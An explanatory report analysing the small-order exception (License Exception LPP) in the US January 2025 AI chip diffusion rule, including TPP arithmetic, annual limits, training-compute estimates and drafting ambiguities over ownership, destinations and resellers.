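# The exception for small AI chip orders in the January 2025 US AI diffusion rule

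## What the small-order exception was and why the rule had one

The small-order exception, officially License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP), let sellers ship limited quantities of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to most of the world without applying for a US export license. It was one section, 15 CFR 740.29, of a much larger rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. The exception covered even the most powerful chips on the market. "Low" referred to the total computing power that one owner could receive in a year, which was limited to roughly that of 1,700 H100s, a data-center chip made by the American company Nvidia.

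The exception was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the diffusion rule. The rule was meant to control where companies could assemble the very large clusters of chips that developers use to train the most capable AI models. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and according to BIS, training an advanced model takes thousands of chips running for several months or more. Many buyers of AI chips want far fewer. Because the rule covered every sale of such chips worldwide, it needed a way to let ordinary purchases through.

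### Licenses and license exceptions

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president authority to regulate exports of sensitive goods and directs the Commerce Department to carry out most of that regulation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, outlines the system in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision on the diffusion rule. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, requires licenses to export them, and investigates civil and criminal violations. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this for commercial goods, including those that also have military uses.

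A license permits a particular export, and the seller must apply to BIS and wait for approval before shipping. A license exception removes the need to apply. BIS's *Part 740*, the part of the regulations that contains the exceptions, defines one as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise require a license. According to the University of Washington's *License Exceptions*, the seller does not need written approval from Commerce beforehand. The seller decides whether a sale meets the conditions, and if it is wrong, it has exported without a license. BIS does not review each sale in advance and relies instead on any certificates and notices the exception requires.

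### What the diffusion rule changed

US controls on AI chips began in October 2022 with a license requirement for China. In October 2023 BIS extended the requirement to other countries on its lists for national security concerns (Country Group D:1), missile technology concerns (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). It also began to require licenses for companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country, wherever they were buying. Ordinary companies in other countries, such as Malaysia or Brazil, could still buy any number of chips without a license.

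Those early controls rested on a finding that even a small number of advanced chips could help the armed forces and intelligence services of certain countries. With the diffusion rule, BIS turned to the danger of large clusters in countries that were not themselves a concern. It argued that models trained on such clusters might lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It also argued that any large store of chips abroad increased the risk of theft or of diversion to a user or place that the export rules forbid. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries, in countries without controls, to buy chips they could not buy at home.

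BIS's answer was to require a license for advanced AI chips going to any destination in the world, allies included, and then to exempt the trade it considered safe. The requirement would let the agency scrutinize risky sales and see where chips were going and who was using them. (The diffusion rule also placed controls on model weights, the numerical values that a model acquires in training, but these had no bearing on small chip orders.)

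The rule is usually described as dividing countries into three tiers, although the word "tier" does not appear in it. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose the partners because their governments had measures against diversion and because it expected firms there to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies based in Tier 1 could generally keep buying chips in any quantity without a license once they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, for which BIS would presume that license applications should be denied. Tier 2 was every other country, so Poland and Switzerland were in the same position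 as India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. The rules that applied to a company depended on its headquarters as well as its location, so the Singapore office of a Chinese company faced the Tier 3 rules.

### The routes open to a Tier 2 buyer

Most buyers in Tier 2 had four ways to get advanced AI chips or access to them. Two relied on "validated end users", companies that BIS had vetted in advance and had agreed to security conditions. The regulation measures chip quantities in total processing performance (TPP), a unit of computing power. The table converts these quantities to H100s at about 15,800 TPP each.

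| Route | What it took | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | A certificate from the buyer and notice to BIS | About 1,700 H100s per owner per year |
| License within the country cap | BIS approval of an application | About 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027 |
| National validated end user | BIS approval of a company to run data centers at named sites | About 40,000 H100s per company per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
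| Capacity from a universal validated end user | A data center that a vetted Tier 1 company had built in the region | 7 percent of that company's AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country |

According to a White House fact sheet of January 2025, a government that aligned its export controls and technology security with those of the United States could double its country cap to 100,000 chips. BIS would presume that license applications deserved approval until a country reached its cap, and would refuse them after that.

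The small-order exception was the only one of the four routes that let a Tier 2 buyer own chips without the US government approving either the buyer or the sale. Validated status required what BIS described as an intensive application process, with several government departments reviewing the application. A license application required a purchase order, and the license generally expired after a year. A customer of a universal validated end user needed neither, but it was using chips that someone else owned.

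### Terms of the exception, and BIS's reason for it

Under the exception, one owner, which BIS defined as the ultimate parent company, could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of advanced chips in a calendar year. The limit covered all shipments from all sellers combined. The seller had to export directly to the owner, not through a distributor, and the exception did not cover transfers between parties within a country. It also excluded Tier 3 countries and any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one. The general prohibitions on dangerous uses and users still applied. Before the first shipment, the seller had to obtain a signed certificate from the buyer, then forward it to BIS within 30 days of the export. A shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s, required advance notice to BIS. Tier 1 buyers could also use the exception, but most had little reason to because their own exception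 had no limit.

BIS explained that the exception was for "quantities well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models" and would let transactions unrelated to such models continue unimpeded as long as BIS received notice. The White House added that the overwhelming majority of chip orders, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations, were small enough to qualify. It called the arrangement an improvement over the status quo, but that could be true only for countries where sellers already needed a license. Orders from countries such as Malaysia and Brazil had previously required neither a certificate nor a notice, and under the exception they required both.

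BIS's other numbers support the phrase "well below". BIS based the allowances for national validated end users on the clusters that the largest models require, and set them about 12 months behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. The allowance for the first quarter of 2025 was 633,000,000 TPP, and the small-order limit was about 4 percent of that. An owner that took the full amount three years running would have held less than 2 percent of the 2027 allowance. On BIS's own estimates, no single buyer could have trained a leading model with chips from the exception alone.

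That reasoning depends on the chips staying with the buyer. BIS had justified its 2022 and 2023 controls on the ground that even small quantities were dangerous in the hands of certain military and intelligence services, and it repeated that finding in the diffusion rule. A shipment of 1,700 H100s could therefore be harmless at a research institute in Chile but dangerous if it was then sent to a Chinese military laboratory. The order is the same size in both cases, so the risk depends on who the buyer is and what happens after delivery. On those points, the exception relied mostly on the buyer's signed statement and the seller's care.

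### Why small orders fell outside the country caps

Chips sold under the exception did not count against a country's cap because of how BIS planned to calculate the total. It would add up the computing power of the chips it had licensed to each country from 2025 onward, using the purchase orders submitted with license applications. Small orders required no application, so they were not included. One passage in the rule's introduction refers more loosely to counting all exports and reexports of advanced chips, but the regulation itself refers to items "licensed to each destination". BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the press release that accompanied the rule, states that low-volume orders neither counted against the country allocations nor were affected by them.

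A single large data-center project could have used up a country's whole allocation. BIS would then have turned down further license applications from that country until the end of 2027 unless it revised the cap, but small buyers there could still have obtained chips under the exception. The rule capped what each owner could receive under the exception but set no total for the exception as a whole, so a country could have accumulated any amount of computing power through small orders if enough separate owners placed them.

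### Four months on paper

BIS announced the diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and the rule took legal effect the same day. BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it so that they could study the new requirements and comment on them. Companies never had to comply with those requirements, because on 13 May the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule, and told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS now made three objections, none of them specific to small orders: the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

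A year later, GAO found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect despite the announcement, though the government was acting as if it were gone. BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also states that the rule "has never been enforced."

The small-order exception officially existed in early 2025. BIS posted *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* on its website as current regulation in February, and a notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, created a code for it in the Automated Export System, the government's electronic system for export filings. A seller could in principle have entered that code for a shipment. But the license requirement that the exception waived did not yet apply across much of Tier 2, and a seller who needed no license had no reason to collect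 certificates or track an annual limit.

The exception therefore never operated under a rule in force for everyone. No country filled its cap while small orders continued outside it, and BIS never had a full year of certificates to compare. The remaining evidence is indirect: the wording of the regulation, arithmetic from its limits, and cases of chip smuggling under other rules. This evidence can show what the exception allowed and what smugglers were capable of, but not how many honest buyers would have relied on it or how many dishonest ones would have exploited it.

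Whom did the exception serve, and would those buyers have been worse off applying for an ordinary license? Could someone have abused it by splitting one large purchase among many owners, each under the limit, to assemble the kind of cluster the diffusion rule was meant to prevent?

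## Counting an order against the annual limit

Before using the small-order exception, a seller had to work out how much of the buyer's annual limit the order would use up. The limit was 26,900,000 TPP of computing power, so the number of chips it allowed depended on the model. It allowed 1,699 H100s a year.

### How the regulation measures a chip

BIS's formula for TPP is in the technical notes to entry 3A090 of the control list, the entry for advanced chips:

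TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can in theory perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models consist largely of these steps. Manufacturers count each one as two operations on their data sheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. A seller could therefore multiply the data sheet's figure, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length without doubling it.

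The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Chips usually process short numbers faster than long ones, and the formula compensates for this. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. BIS bases the score on the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises for "dense" calculations, in which the chip processes every number. Nvidia often advertises a second figure, up to twice as high, for "sparse" calculations that skip some of the zeros. A seller who used that figure by mistake could count up to twice the correct amount against the limit.

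The H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,824. The limit of 26,900,000 TPP therefore allows 1,699 H100s. An order for 1,700 would total 26,900,800 TPP, which exceeds the limit by about a twentieth of one chip, so BIS probably started from 1,700 H100s and rounded the total down. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, uses the H100's 8-bit speed instead and gets a TPP of 15,831 and the same 1,699 chips.

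Advertised speeds are higher than chips can sustain. According to Patel and colleagues, an H100's best sustained speed is more than 25 percent below the published one. They hoped the rule would push Nvidia and its competitor AMD to publish more realistic figures, since a lower advertised speed would have let each customer buy more chips.

### Which chips counted

The limit covered chips in category 3A090.a. A data-center chip is in this category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, so the second test covers chips that are small but powerful for their size. The H100 easily meets both tests, with a performance density of about 19.

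Servers, circuit boards and other computer equipment containing such chips, which fall under a separate entry, 4A090.a, also counted toward the limit. So did equipment that BIS already controlled for another reason, such as encryption, if it reached the same performance. The regulation lists these items in paragraphs ending in ".z". For a server, the seller added up the TPP of the chips inside.

BIS left one category of encryption equipment, 5A002.z, off the list of goods that could use the exception. However, it included the category in the buyer's certificate and in the definition of what counts toward the limit, and it marked the exception as available for that category in the control list. The omission looks like a drafting error, but a careful exporter would have wanted BIS to confirm that.

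Weaker data-center chips, such as Nvidia's L40 and AMD's MI210, were in category 3A090.b. BIS did not require a worldwide license for them, so they did not count against the limit. Powerful gaming chips such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 had a separate exception, which did not require notifying BIS of sales to Tier 2.

### How many chips the limit allowed

The table applies the formula to five Nvidia chips and to Rubin, the generation after them. The last column gives the limit in servers of eight chips, because companies commonly buy them that way. A buyer could have received 212 H100 servers, or 1,696 chips.

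| Chip | Dense operations per second | TPP | Chips per year | Eight-chip servers per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion at 16 bits | 4,992 | 5,388 | 673 |
| H100 | 989 trillion at 16 bits | 15,824 | 1,699 | 212 |
| H200 | 989 trillion at 16 bits | 15,824 | 1,699 | 212 |
| B200 | 4,500 trillion at 8 bits | 36,000 | 747 | 93 |
| B300 | 13,500 trillion at 4 bits | 54,000 | 498 | 62 |
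| Rubin (preliminary) | 17,500 trillion at 8 bits | 140,000 | 192 | 24 |

The B200 figure comes from Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026), which gives 36,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second for a server with eight B200s. The B300 and Rubin figures come from Nvidia's specifications for its HGX server platform. *Comparing NVIDIA Tensor Core GPUs*, from the hardware seller Exxact, lists the same processing speeds for the H200 and the H100, so their figures match.

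The falling chip counts would have tightened the limit only for buyers whose computing needs were growing. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats them as a sign that the limit would become more restrictive. It estimates that 1,700 H100s were equivalent to about 742 B200s, or 448 of the faster version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in its GB300 systems, and would be equivalent to about 217 typical chips of 2027. Nvidia's preliminary figures for Rubin suggest a slightly steeper fall. But measured in TPP, 192 Rubins match 1,699 H100s, so a hospital that could run its models on the 2025 allowance could still run them on the 2027 one.

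However, TPP is an imperfect measure of useful work, as newer chips show. The B300 scores high because of its 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful mainly for running trained models. At 8 and 16 bits, it is no faster than the B200. A buyer who used the whole limit on B300s would therefore have received a third less 8-bit computing power than one who used it on B200s. At 16 bits, 192 Rubins are less than half as fast as 1,699 H100s.

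The difference is greatest for traditional scientific computing, such as physics simulations, which often needs 64-bit precision. By Exxact's figures, a year's allowance of H100s has about four times the 64-bit speed of a year's allowance of B200s, and nearly 200 times that of a year's allowance of B300s. A physics institute using the exception would therefore have done better with the older H100s.

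TPP also doesn't measure memory. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100, which helps it run large models, but each chip used up the same amount of the limit. When BIS eased its policy on some chip exports to China in 2026, it set a ceiling on memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory) as well as a TPP ceiling of 21,000, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

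### One limit per owner per calendar year

The figure of 1,700 was an annual limit, though it is easy to mistake for a limit on each order. Patel and colleagues write at one point of "GPU shipments under 1,699 H100 equivalents", although elsewhere they correctly give the limit as per customer per calendar year. CSIS says that companies could acquire up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a license but does not mention that the allowance renewed each year. The Census Bureau's notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, gives the correct period but says "per end user", when the regulation counts by owner.

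The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation, *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), limited the combined total of a year's shipments from all sellers, but not the number of shipments or sellers. Chips that the owner received under a license did not count toward the limit.

Suppose a Brazilian company buys 800 H100s from one supplier in March and 600 from another in June, then asks a third supplier for 400 in October. The first two orders use up 22,153,600 TPP and leave 4,746,400, so the third supplier can send 299 H100s or 131 B200s. To get the other 101 H100s, the company needs a license or has to wait until January. Each order is well below 1,700 chips, but filling the third completely would break the limit. The third supplier can't see the other two sales, so it has to rely on what the buyer tells it.

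The limit reset each January, so a company could have received 1,699 H100s in December 2025 and another 1,699 in January 2026, for a total of 3,398 within a few weeks, without needing a license or breaking the rule. A third allowance in January 2027 would have brought the total to 5,097 in little more than a year. That was the most one owner could receive from 2025 through 2027. BIS could have prevented this by applying the limit to any 12-month period.

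The regulation is unclear about shipments that cross the new year. It limits "exports and reexports" per calendar year, which suggests that the date of departure matters, but it defines the running total as what the owner has "received" in the year. A shipment that left on 29 December and arrived on 5 January could count toward either year's limit. If the buyer had already used up one of those limits, the shipment's legality would depend on which year it counted toward.

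It was also unclear which shipments counted in the first year. Patel and colleagues say that shipments from 13 January 2025 would count against the 2025 limit, but they call it an open question how anyone would report those made before companies had to comply. The wording of the exception gives their reading little support, because only shipments made under the exception counted, and before 15 May a seller to Malaysia or Brazil needed no exception. If earlier shipments did not count, a buyer in either country could have bought freely until mid-May and then received a full year's allowance by December.

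### What one year's chips could train

BIS said the limit was "well below" what the most advanced models require, and one can check this claim against the size of a training run. BIS measured training by the total number of calculations and controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It expected models trained at that scale, the next generation at the time, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

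Suppose that an owner puts all 1,699 H100s into a single cluster and trains one model for 90 days, using 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose also that the chips average 40 percent of their advertised speed, to allow for time lost to moving data, failures and restarts. (If the real maximum is 25 percent below the advertised speed, this is a little over half of what the chips can do.) The total is then:

1,699 chips × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations

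That is about one-nineteenth of 10²⁶. At the same rate the cluster would need 4.7 years to reach BIS's line.

BIS's notes to the control list also give a rule of thumb that the number of operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of training data. For a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. By this rule, 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations would train a substantial general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters on about 12 trillion tokens.

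The result depends on the assumptions, and an ambitious owner could improve on most of them. Training in 8-bit arithmetic doubles the theoretical speed of an H100, although not every training method works at the lower precision. The next table uses the 40 percent figure throughout.

| Chips | Length of run | Arithmetic | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,699 (one annual limit) | 90 days | 16-bit | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 5% |
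| 1,699 | 90 days | 8-bit | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 10% |
| 1,699 | One year | 16-bit | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21% |
| 3,398 (December and January) | 90 days | 16-bit | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 10% |
| 5,097 (three annual limits) | One year | 8-bit | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 127% |

Only the last case exceeds the threshold, and the owner could not have started that run before January 2027 or finished it before 2028. Leading developers would have moved well past 10²⁶ by then, so BIS's claim holds under any reasonable assumptions.

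That claim applies only to the most advanced models, however. CSIS estimates that training GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the best models of 2023 and early 2024, took around 10²⁵ operations each. The H100s allowed under one year's limit could perform that many operations in about six months of 16-bit training. An owner with enough skill and data could therefore have trained a model on the scale of the leading models of a year or two earlier.

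### How well the claim has aged

The limit has shrunk relative to the largest clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the computing performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, so 1,699 H100s were less than 1 percent of its chip count. If that pace of growth continued, the leading system of December 2026 would be about five times as powerful as Colossus was in March 2025, and a limit fixed in TPP would be a fifth as large relative to it.

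The chips allowed under the annual limit can now produce more capable models. A week after BIS published the diffusion rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 that needed a fraction of the computing power. R1 is built on V3, which DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The company reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3's full training run, not counting earlier research and experiments. A cluster of 1,699 H100s provides that many chip-hours in 68 days, so one buyer's annual allowance could have trained V3, a leading open model.

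In *Silent Saboteurs*, a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) argue that this does not undermine the case for large clusters. Better methods have always improved AI models alongside greater computing power, and they expect leading developers to adopt DeepSeek's techniques and keep building bigger systems. This is a good defense of BIS's claim as worded, since the best-equipped developers stay ahead, but it is less reassuring about the dangers BIS gave as its reason for the rule. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon depends on its own capabilities rather than on how far it trails the best model, and better methods let the same number of chips produce a more capable model. BIS called computing power a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, but the consensus it cited was about models with the same architecture, and DeepSeek had changed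 the architecture.

The owner of a small cluster also does not have to train a model from scratch. Developers had published the weights of many capable models, and BIS did not control these. Anyone could train such a model further, using up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher, before the result could fall under BIS's controls. A 90-day run on one year's H100s would use about a fifth of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

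Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An eight-chip B200 server has 1,440 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the whole model. The 93 servers that one owner could receive in a year could run 93 copies, each serving many users at once. Running models became more important with o1 and R1, which give better answers when they use more computing power on a problem. BIS compared its limit only with what training requires, which doesn't show how much someone could do with 1,699 H100s and a downloaded model.

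## Checking whether the buyer and the delivery qualified

An order within the annual limit still had to pass five tests before a seller could ship it under the small-order exception. BIS set them out in section 740.29:

1. The chips could not go to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5).
2. Neither the owner nor its ultimate parent could have its headquarters in one of those places.
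3. The seller could not supply any use or user that Part 744 of the export regulations forbids.
4. The seller had to deliver directly to the owner.
5. The shipment had to be an export from the United States or a reexport from one foreign country to another. A sale within a single foreign country did not qualify.

These tests were easy to apply when a manufacturer shipped to an independent company in Chile. They were harder to apply when the buyer was a public university or part of a corporate group, when one organization owned the chips and another ran them, or when the sale went through a reseller. BIS's regulations conflicted on whether Vietnam and the Gulf states qualified as destinations.

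### Which destinations qualified

*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists the countries in group D:5. They include China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon, Zimbabwe and Cyprus, a member of the European Union. A hospital in Cyprus could have received no H100s under the exception, while one in Greece could have received 1,699 a year.

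Under section 740.29, every destination outside D:5 and Macau qualified. But one of the general restrictions on license exceptions in section 740.2 covers advanced chips going to countries of national security concern (D:1) or missile technology concern (D:4). For those shipments, a seller may use only the exceptions listed in paragraph (a)(9)(ii). BIS revised that list in the diffusion rule, adding the new exception for chip manufacturing and storage and the Tier 1 exception (for model weights only), but not the small-order exception.

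The restriction does not apply to countries that are also in group A:5 or A:6, two lists of closer partners, so Israel is exempt despite being in D:4. The D:4 countries it covers include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan. The D:1 countries it covers include Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Mongolia, Armenia and Georgia.

Taken literally, the omission meant that sellers could not use the small-order exception for any of these countries. Section 740.2 is titled "Restrictions on all License Exceptions", and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) that, under this paragraph, exports of the chips concerned "may only be made through the license exceptions specified therein". The literal reading also fits BIS's earlier concern about small quantities, since an exception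 for small orders would have considerably loosened the license requirement BIS had imposed on these countries in 2023.

Yet most of what officials published about the exception suggests that it was available everywhere outside D:5 and Macau. BIS described it that way in the introduction to the diffusion rule, and the Census Bureau's notice on the filing code, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, lists only those two exclusions. Gibson Dunn also lists the exception as available throughout Tier 2, in a table that treats D:1 and D:4 separately for weaker chips. But the Census notice largely repeats the terms of section 740.29, and a shipment is not legal merely because the government's filing system accepts its code. Gibson Dunn does not discuss the conflict with section 740.2.

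The White House's claim that the exception improved on the status quo is better evidence of what the government intended. The exception could be an improvement only where sellers already needed licenses, and it did not cover D:5 countries. If it also excluded D:1 and D:4 countries, the claim would have been true almost nowhere.

The control list kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not settle whether the restrictions in section 740.2 apply to the exception. The entries for advanced chips and for computers containing them mark the exception as available and do not mention section 740.2. Several entries for equipment that BIS also controls for other reasons mark it as available but add a note pointing to the restrictions in that section. BIS introduced such notes in April 2024, before the small-order exception existed, so they are weak evidence of what it intended for the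 exception.

The omission was probably a mistake, but a careful seller would not have relied on that guess and would have asked BIS or applied for a license. Under a license, a Saudi university's order for 50 chips would have counted against the same country cap as a national data-center project. Sellers to these countries already needed licenses, so the conflict mattered from January 2025, when the exception could first have made a difference to them. Companies elsewhere did not have to comply with the rule until four months later.

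### Who counted as the owner

The headquarters test applied to the owner of the chips and its ultimate parent, but not to minority shareholders. A Malaysian company with a large Chinese investor could pass if neither the company nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. BIS was much stricter with validated end users, which had to report Chinese shareholdings, except very small stakes in some listed companies, and show that no Chinese interest could control or influence them.

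Ownership also determined whose annual limit an order counted against. Export regulations normally use the term "ultimate consignee" for the party abroad that finally receives the goods, but for this exception BIS defined it in paragraph (h) as "the ultimate parent entity that has ultimate ownership" of the chips. All the companies in a group therefore shared one limit, wherever they were.

In the rule's introduction, however, BIS defined the ultimate consignee as "the entity that has ownership over the items". Under that definition, a subsidiary that bought chips in its own name could have had its own limit. BIS used almost the same wording in the text of the Tier 1 exception, which suggests that it added the reference to the ultimate parent specifically for small orders. Only the regulation binds a seller, so paragraph (h) should prevail over the introduction.

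Suppose an Indian holding company has five subsidiaries, and each orders 400 H100s from a different supplier. Under paragraph (h), the first four orders use 25,318,400 TPP of the group's 26,900,000, and the fifth subsidiary can receive only 99 chips without a license. If each subsidiary had its own limit, all five orders would qualify, and the group could receive as many as 8,495 H100s a year. (Whether a buyer could multiply limits by setting up companies that only appeared independent is a separate question.)

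If a university owned its hospital, the two shared one annual limit of 1,699 H100s. If the university had already bought 1,200 for a research cluster, the hospital could receive no more than 499 that year. A hospital that was an independent foundation and only trained the university's students had its own limit of 1,699. The supplier therefore had to find out who owned the hospital, because the hospital's name would not show this.

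The test is harder to apply when the state owns both institutions. BIS did not explain in Section 740.29 whether a government can be an "ultimate parent entity". If it can, every state university and public hospital in a country might have had to share 1,699 H100s a year. That would have made the exception much less useful to universities and medical institutions, which were among the buyers the White House said it would help. BIS probably did not intend this, but it did not rule it out. In the exception for chip manufacturing, by contrast, it explicitly excluded companies that a foreign government wholly owned or controlled.

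Section 740.29 also does not specify who the ultimate parent of a joint venture is when two companies each hold half the shares. The chips might count against either parent's limit, both parents' limits, or a separate limit for the venture.

The shared limit also affected companies based in Tier 1. Their own exception had no quantity limit, but for chips it covered only deliveries to Tier 1 countries. An American bank could not use it to send chips to its offices in Singapore, Mumbai and São Paulo. Under the small-order exception, the three offices together could receive at most 1,699 H100s a year. Beyond that, the bank needed a license or validated status, or had to rent computing power from someone else.

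### When one organization owned the chips and another ran them

In paragraph (a), BIS gave owners headquartered in Tier 1 countries one alternative to the shared limit. If a different entity will operate the chips, the owner may count them toward that entity's limit instead of its own.

Suppose a US company installs 200 H100s at a university in Kenya. The company still owns the servers, and the university runs them. The company can count the 3,164,800 TPP against the university's limit, which leaves room for another 1,499 H100s that year. The company's own limit is unaffected, so it can do the same for universities in Ghana and Peru. Without the clause, it could supply eight universities with 200 chips each but would need a license for the ninth.

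An Indian company in the same business could not have used the clause. All the servers it owned would have counted against its own limit, even if different customers ran them. BIS did not explain the difference. It may have trusted Tier 1 owners to keep track of their equipment, or wanted to protect American and allied companies that lease servers or provide them as a service.

The clause does not fit well with the rest of section 740.29. The running total in paragraph (h) covers chips that an owner has "received", but the Kenyan university in the example owns none of the 200 chips. It could later order 1,699 H100s and truthfully tell the supplier that it had received nothing as an owner that year. The supplier would know that the 200 chips had used part of the university's limit only if the US company or the university mentioned it. BIS did not require the owner to tell the operator that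 it had used the operator's limit, or to get the operator's agreement.

It is also unclear whether the "different entity" could belong to the owner's group. If it could, the American bank in the earlier example might have counted its Singapore chips against its Singapore subsidiary's limit, its Mumbai chips against its Indian subsidiary's limit, and so on. That would have given a Tier 1 group the separate limits that paragraph (h) denied to everyone else. A narrower reading is that subsidiaries had no limits of their own, because BIS set limits only for ultimate parents. This reading fits the definition better, but nothing in the clause excludes companies in the same group.

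BIS also applied the headquarters test in section 740.29 to the owner rather than the operator. On its own, that test would have let a US company place its servers with the Kenyan branch of a Chinese company. The list in section 740.2 seems to prevent this, because it also governs exports to any entity headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever that entity is, and it does not include the small-order exception. If BIS had corrected the list simply by adding the exception, it would have allowed such placements again. For validated data centers, BIS avoided the problem by requiring both the owner and the operator to have authorization.

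### Forbidden uses and users

A buyer could pass the tests on location and ownership and still be ineligible under Part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts exports based on who will use the goods and for what. Part 744 contains the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutions and individuals that BIS has singled out for license requirements. It also restricts exports for use in weapons of mass destruction or in some supercomputers and chip factories, and exports to certain countries' armed forces and intelligence services.

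A supplier could do some of this checking by searching for names, such as by looking up a Malaysian trading company on the Entity List before accepting its order. Restrictions on use were harder to apply because many of them depend on what the seller knows. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller could not protect itself by ignoring warning signs. BIS publishes a list of these signs, which it calls red flags. The diffusion rule added red flag 28, but it concerned cloud companies that train advanced models for the US subsidiaries of foreign firms, so it did not help sellers judge small chip orders.

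Part 744 was especially important when the owner planned to rent out its chips. Suppose a Malaysian data-center company buys 800 H100s and rents time on them to a Chinese software company. The chips stay in Malaysia and their owner is Malaysian, so the order passes the destination and headquarters tests. Buyers using the Tier 1 exception had to promise not to rent out enough computing power for outsiders to train models above BIS's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. BIS set no such condition for small orders, presumably because so few chips would take too long to train such a model. Section 740.29 therefore did not prevent the rental unless the customer or its project fell under Part 744.

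### Direct delivery and the problem of resellers

Under paragraph (a), the seller had to export or reexport the chips "directly to a single ultimate consignee". BIS wrote in the rule's introduction that sellers could not use the exception for exports or reexports "made through distributors", and the Census Bureau's notice repeats this. But paragraph (d) applied the annual limit even if shipments passed through "more than one intermediate consignee", which implies that other companies could handle the chips on the way.

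These statements are compatible if BIS was distinguishing companies that help deliver goods from companies that resell them. An intermediate consignee is normally an agent, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, that helps get goods to the buyer. A distributor usually buys the goods and resells them. On this reading, a manufacturer could send servers to Kenya through a forwarder in Rotterdam, but not through a distributor that bought them first.

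BIS probably used "directly" to mean that the chips should pass from the seller to the buyer's group without another company owning them in between. It is very unlikely to have meant the word literally, because paragraph (h) makes the ultimate parent the ultimate consignee. A supplier filling an order for an Indian group's Kenyan subsidiary would then have had to send the servers to the head office in India.

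The ban on distributors was a bigger problem for small buyers than for large ones. A cloud company that orders thousands of chips can buy directly from a manufacturer, but a hospital that wants two servers is more likely to go to a reseller, which can import, install and repair the equipment. The table shows how the exception would have applied to different ways of supplying a hospital in Kenya.

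| How the hospital gets its servers | Does the sale qualify? |
|---|---|
| A US manufacturer ships them to the hospital | Yes |
| A US manufacturer ships them through a freight forwarder in Rotterdam | Yes, if the forwarder only handles delivery |
| A US reseller buys them at home and exports them to the hospital | Doubtful: the delivery is direct, but a distributor is involved |
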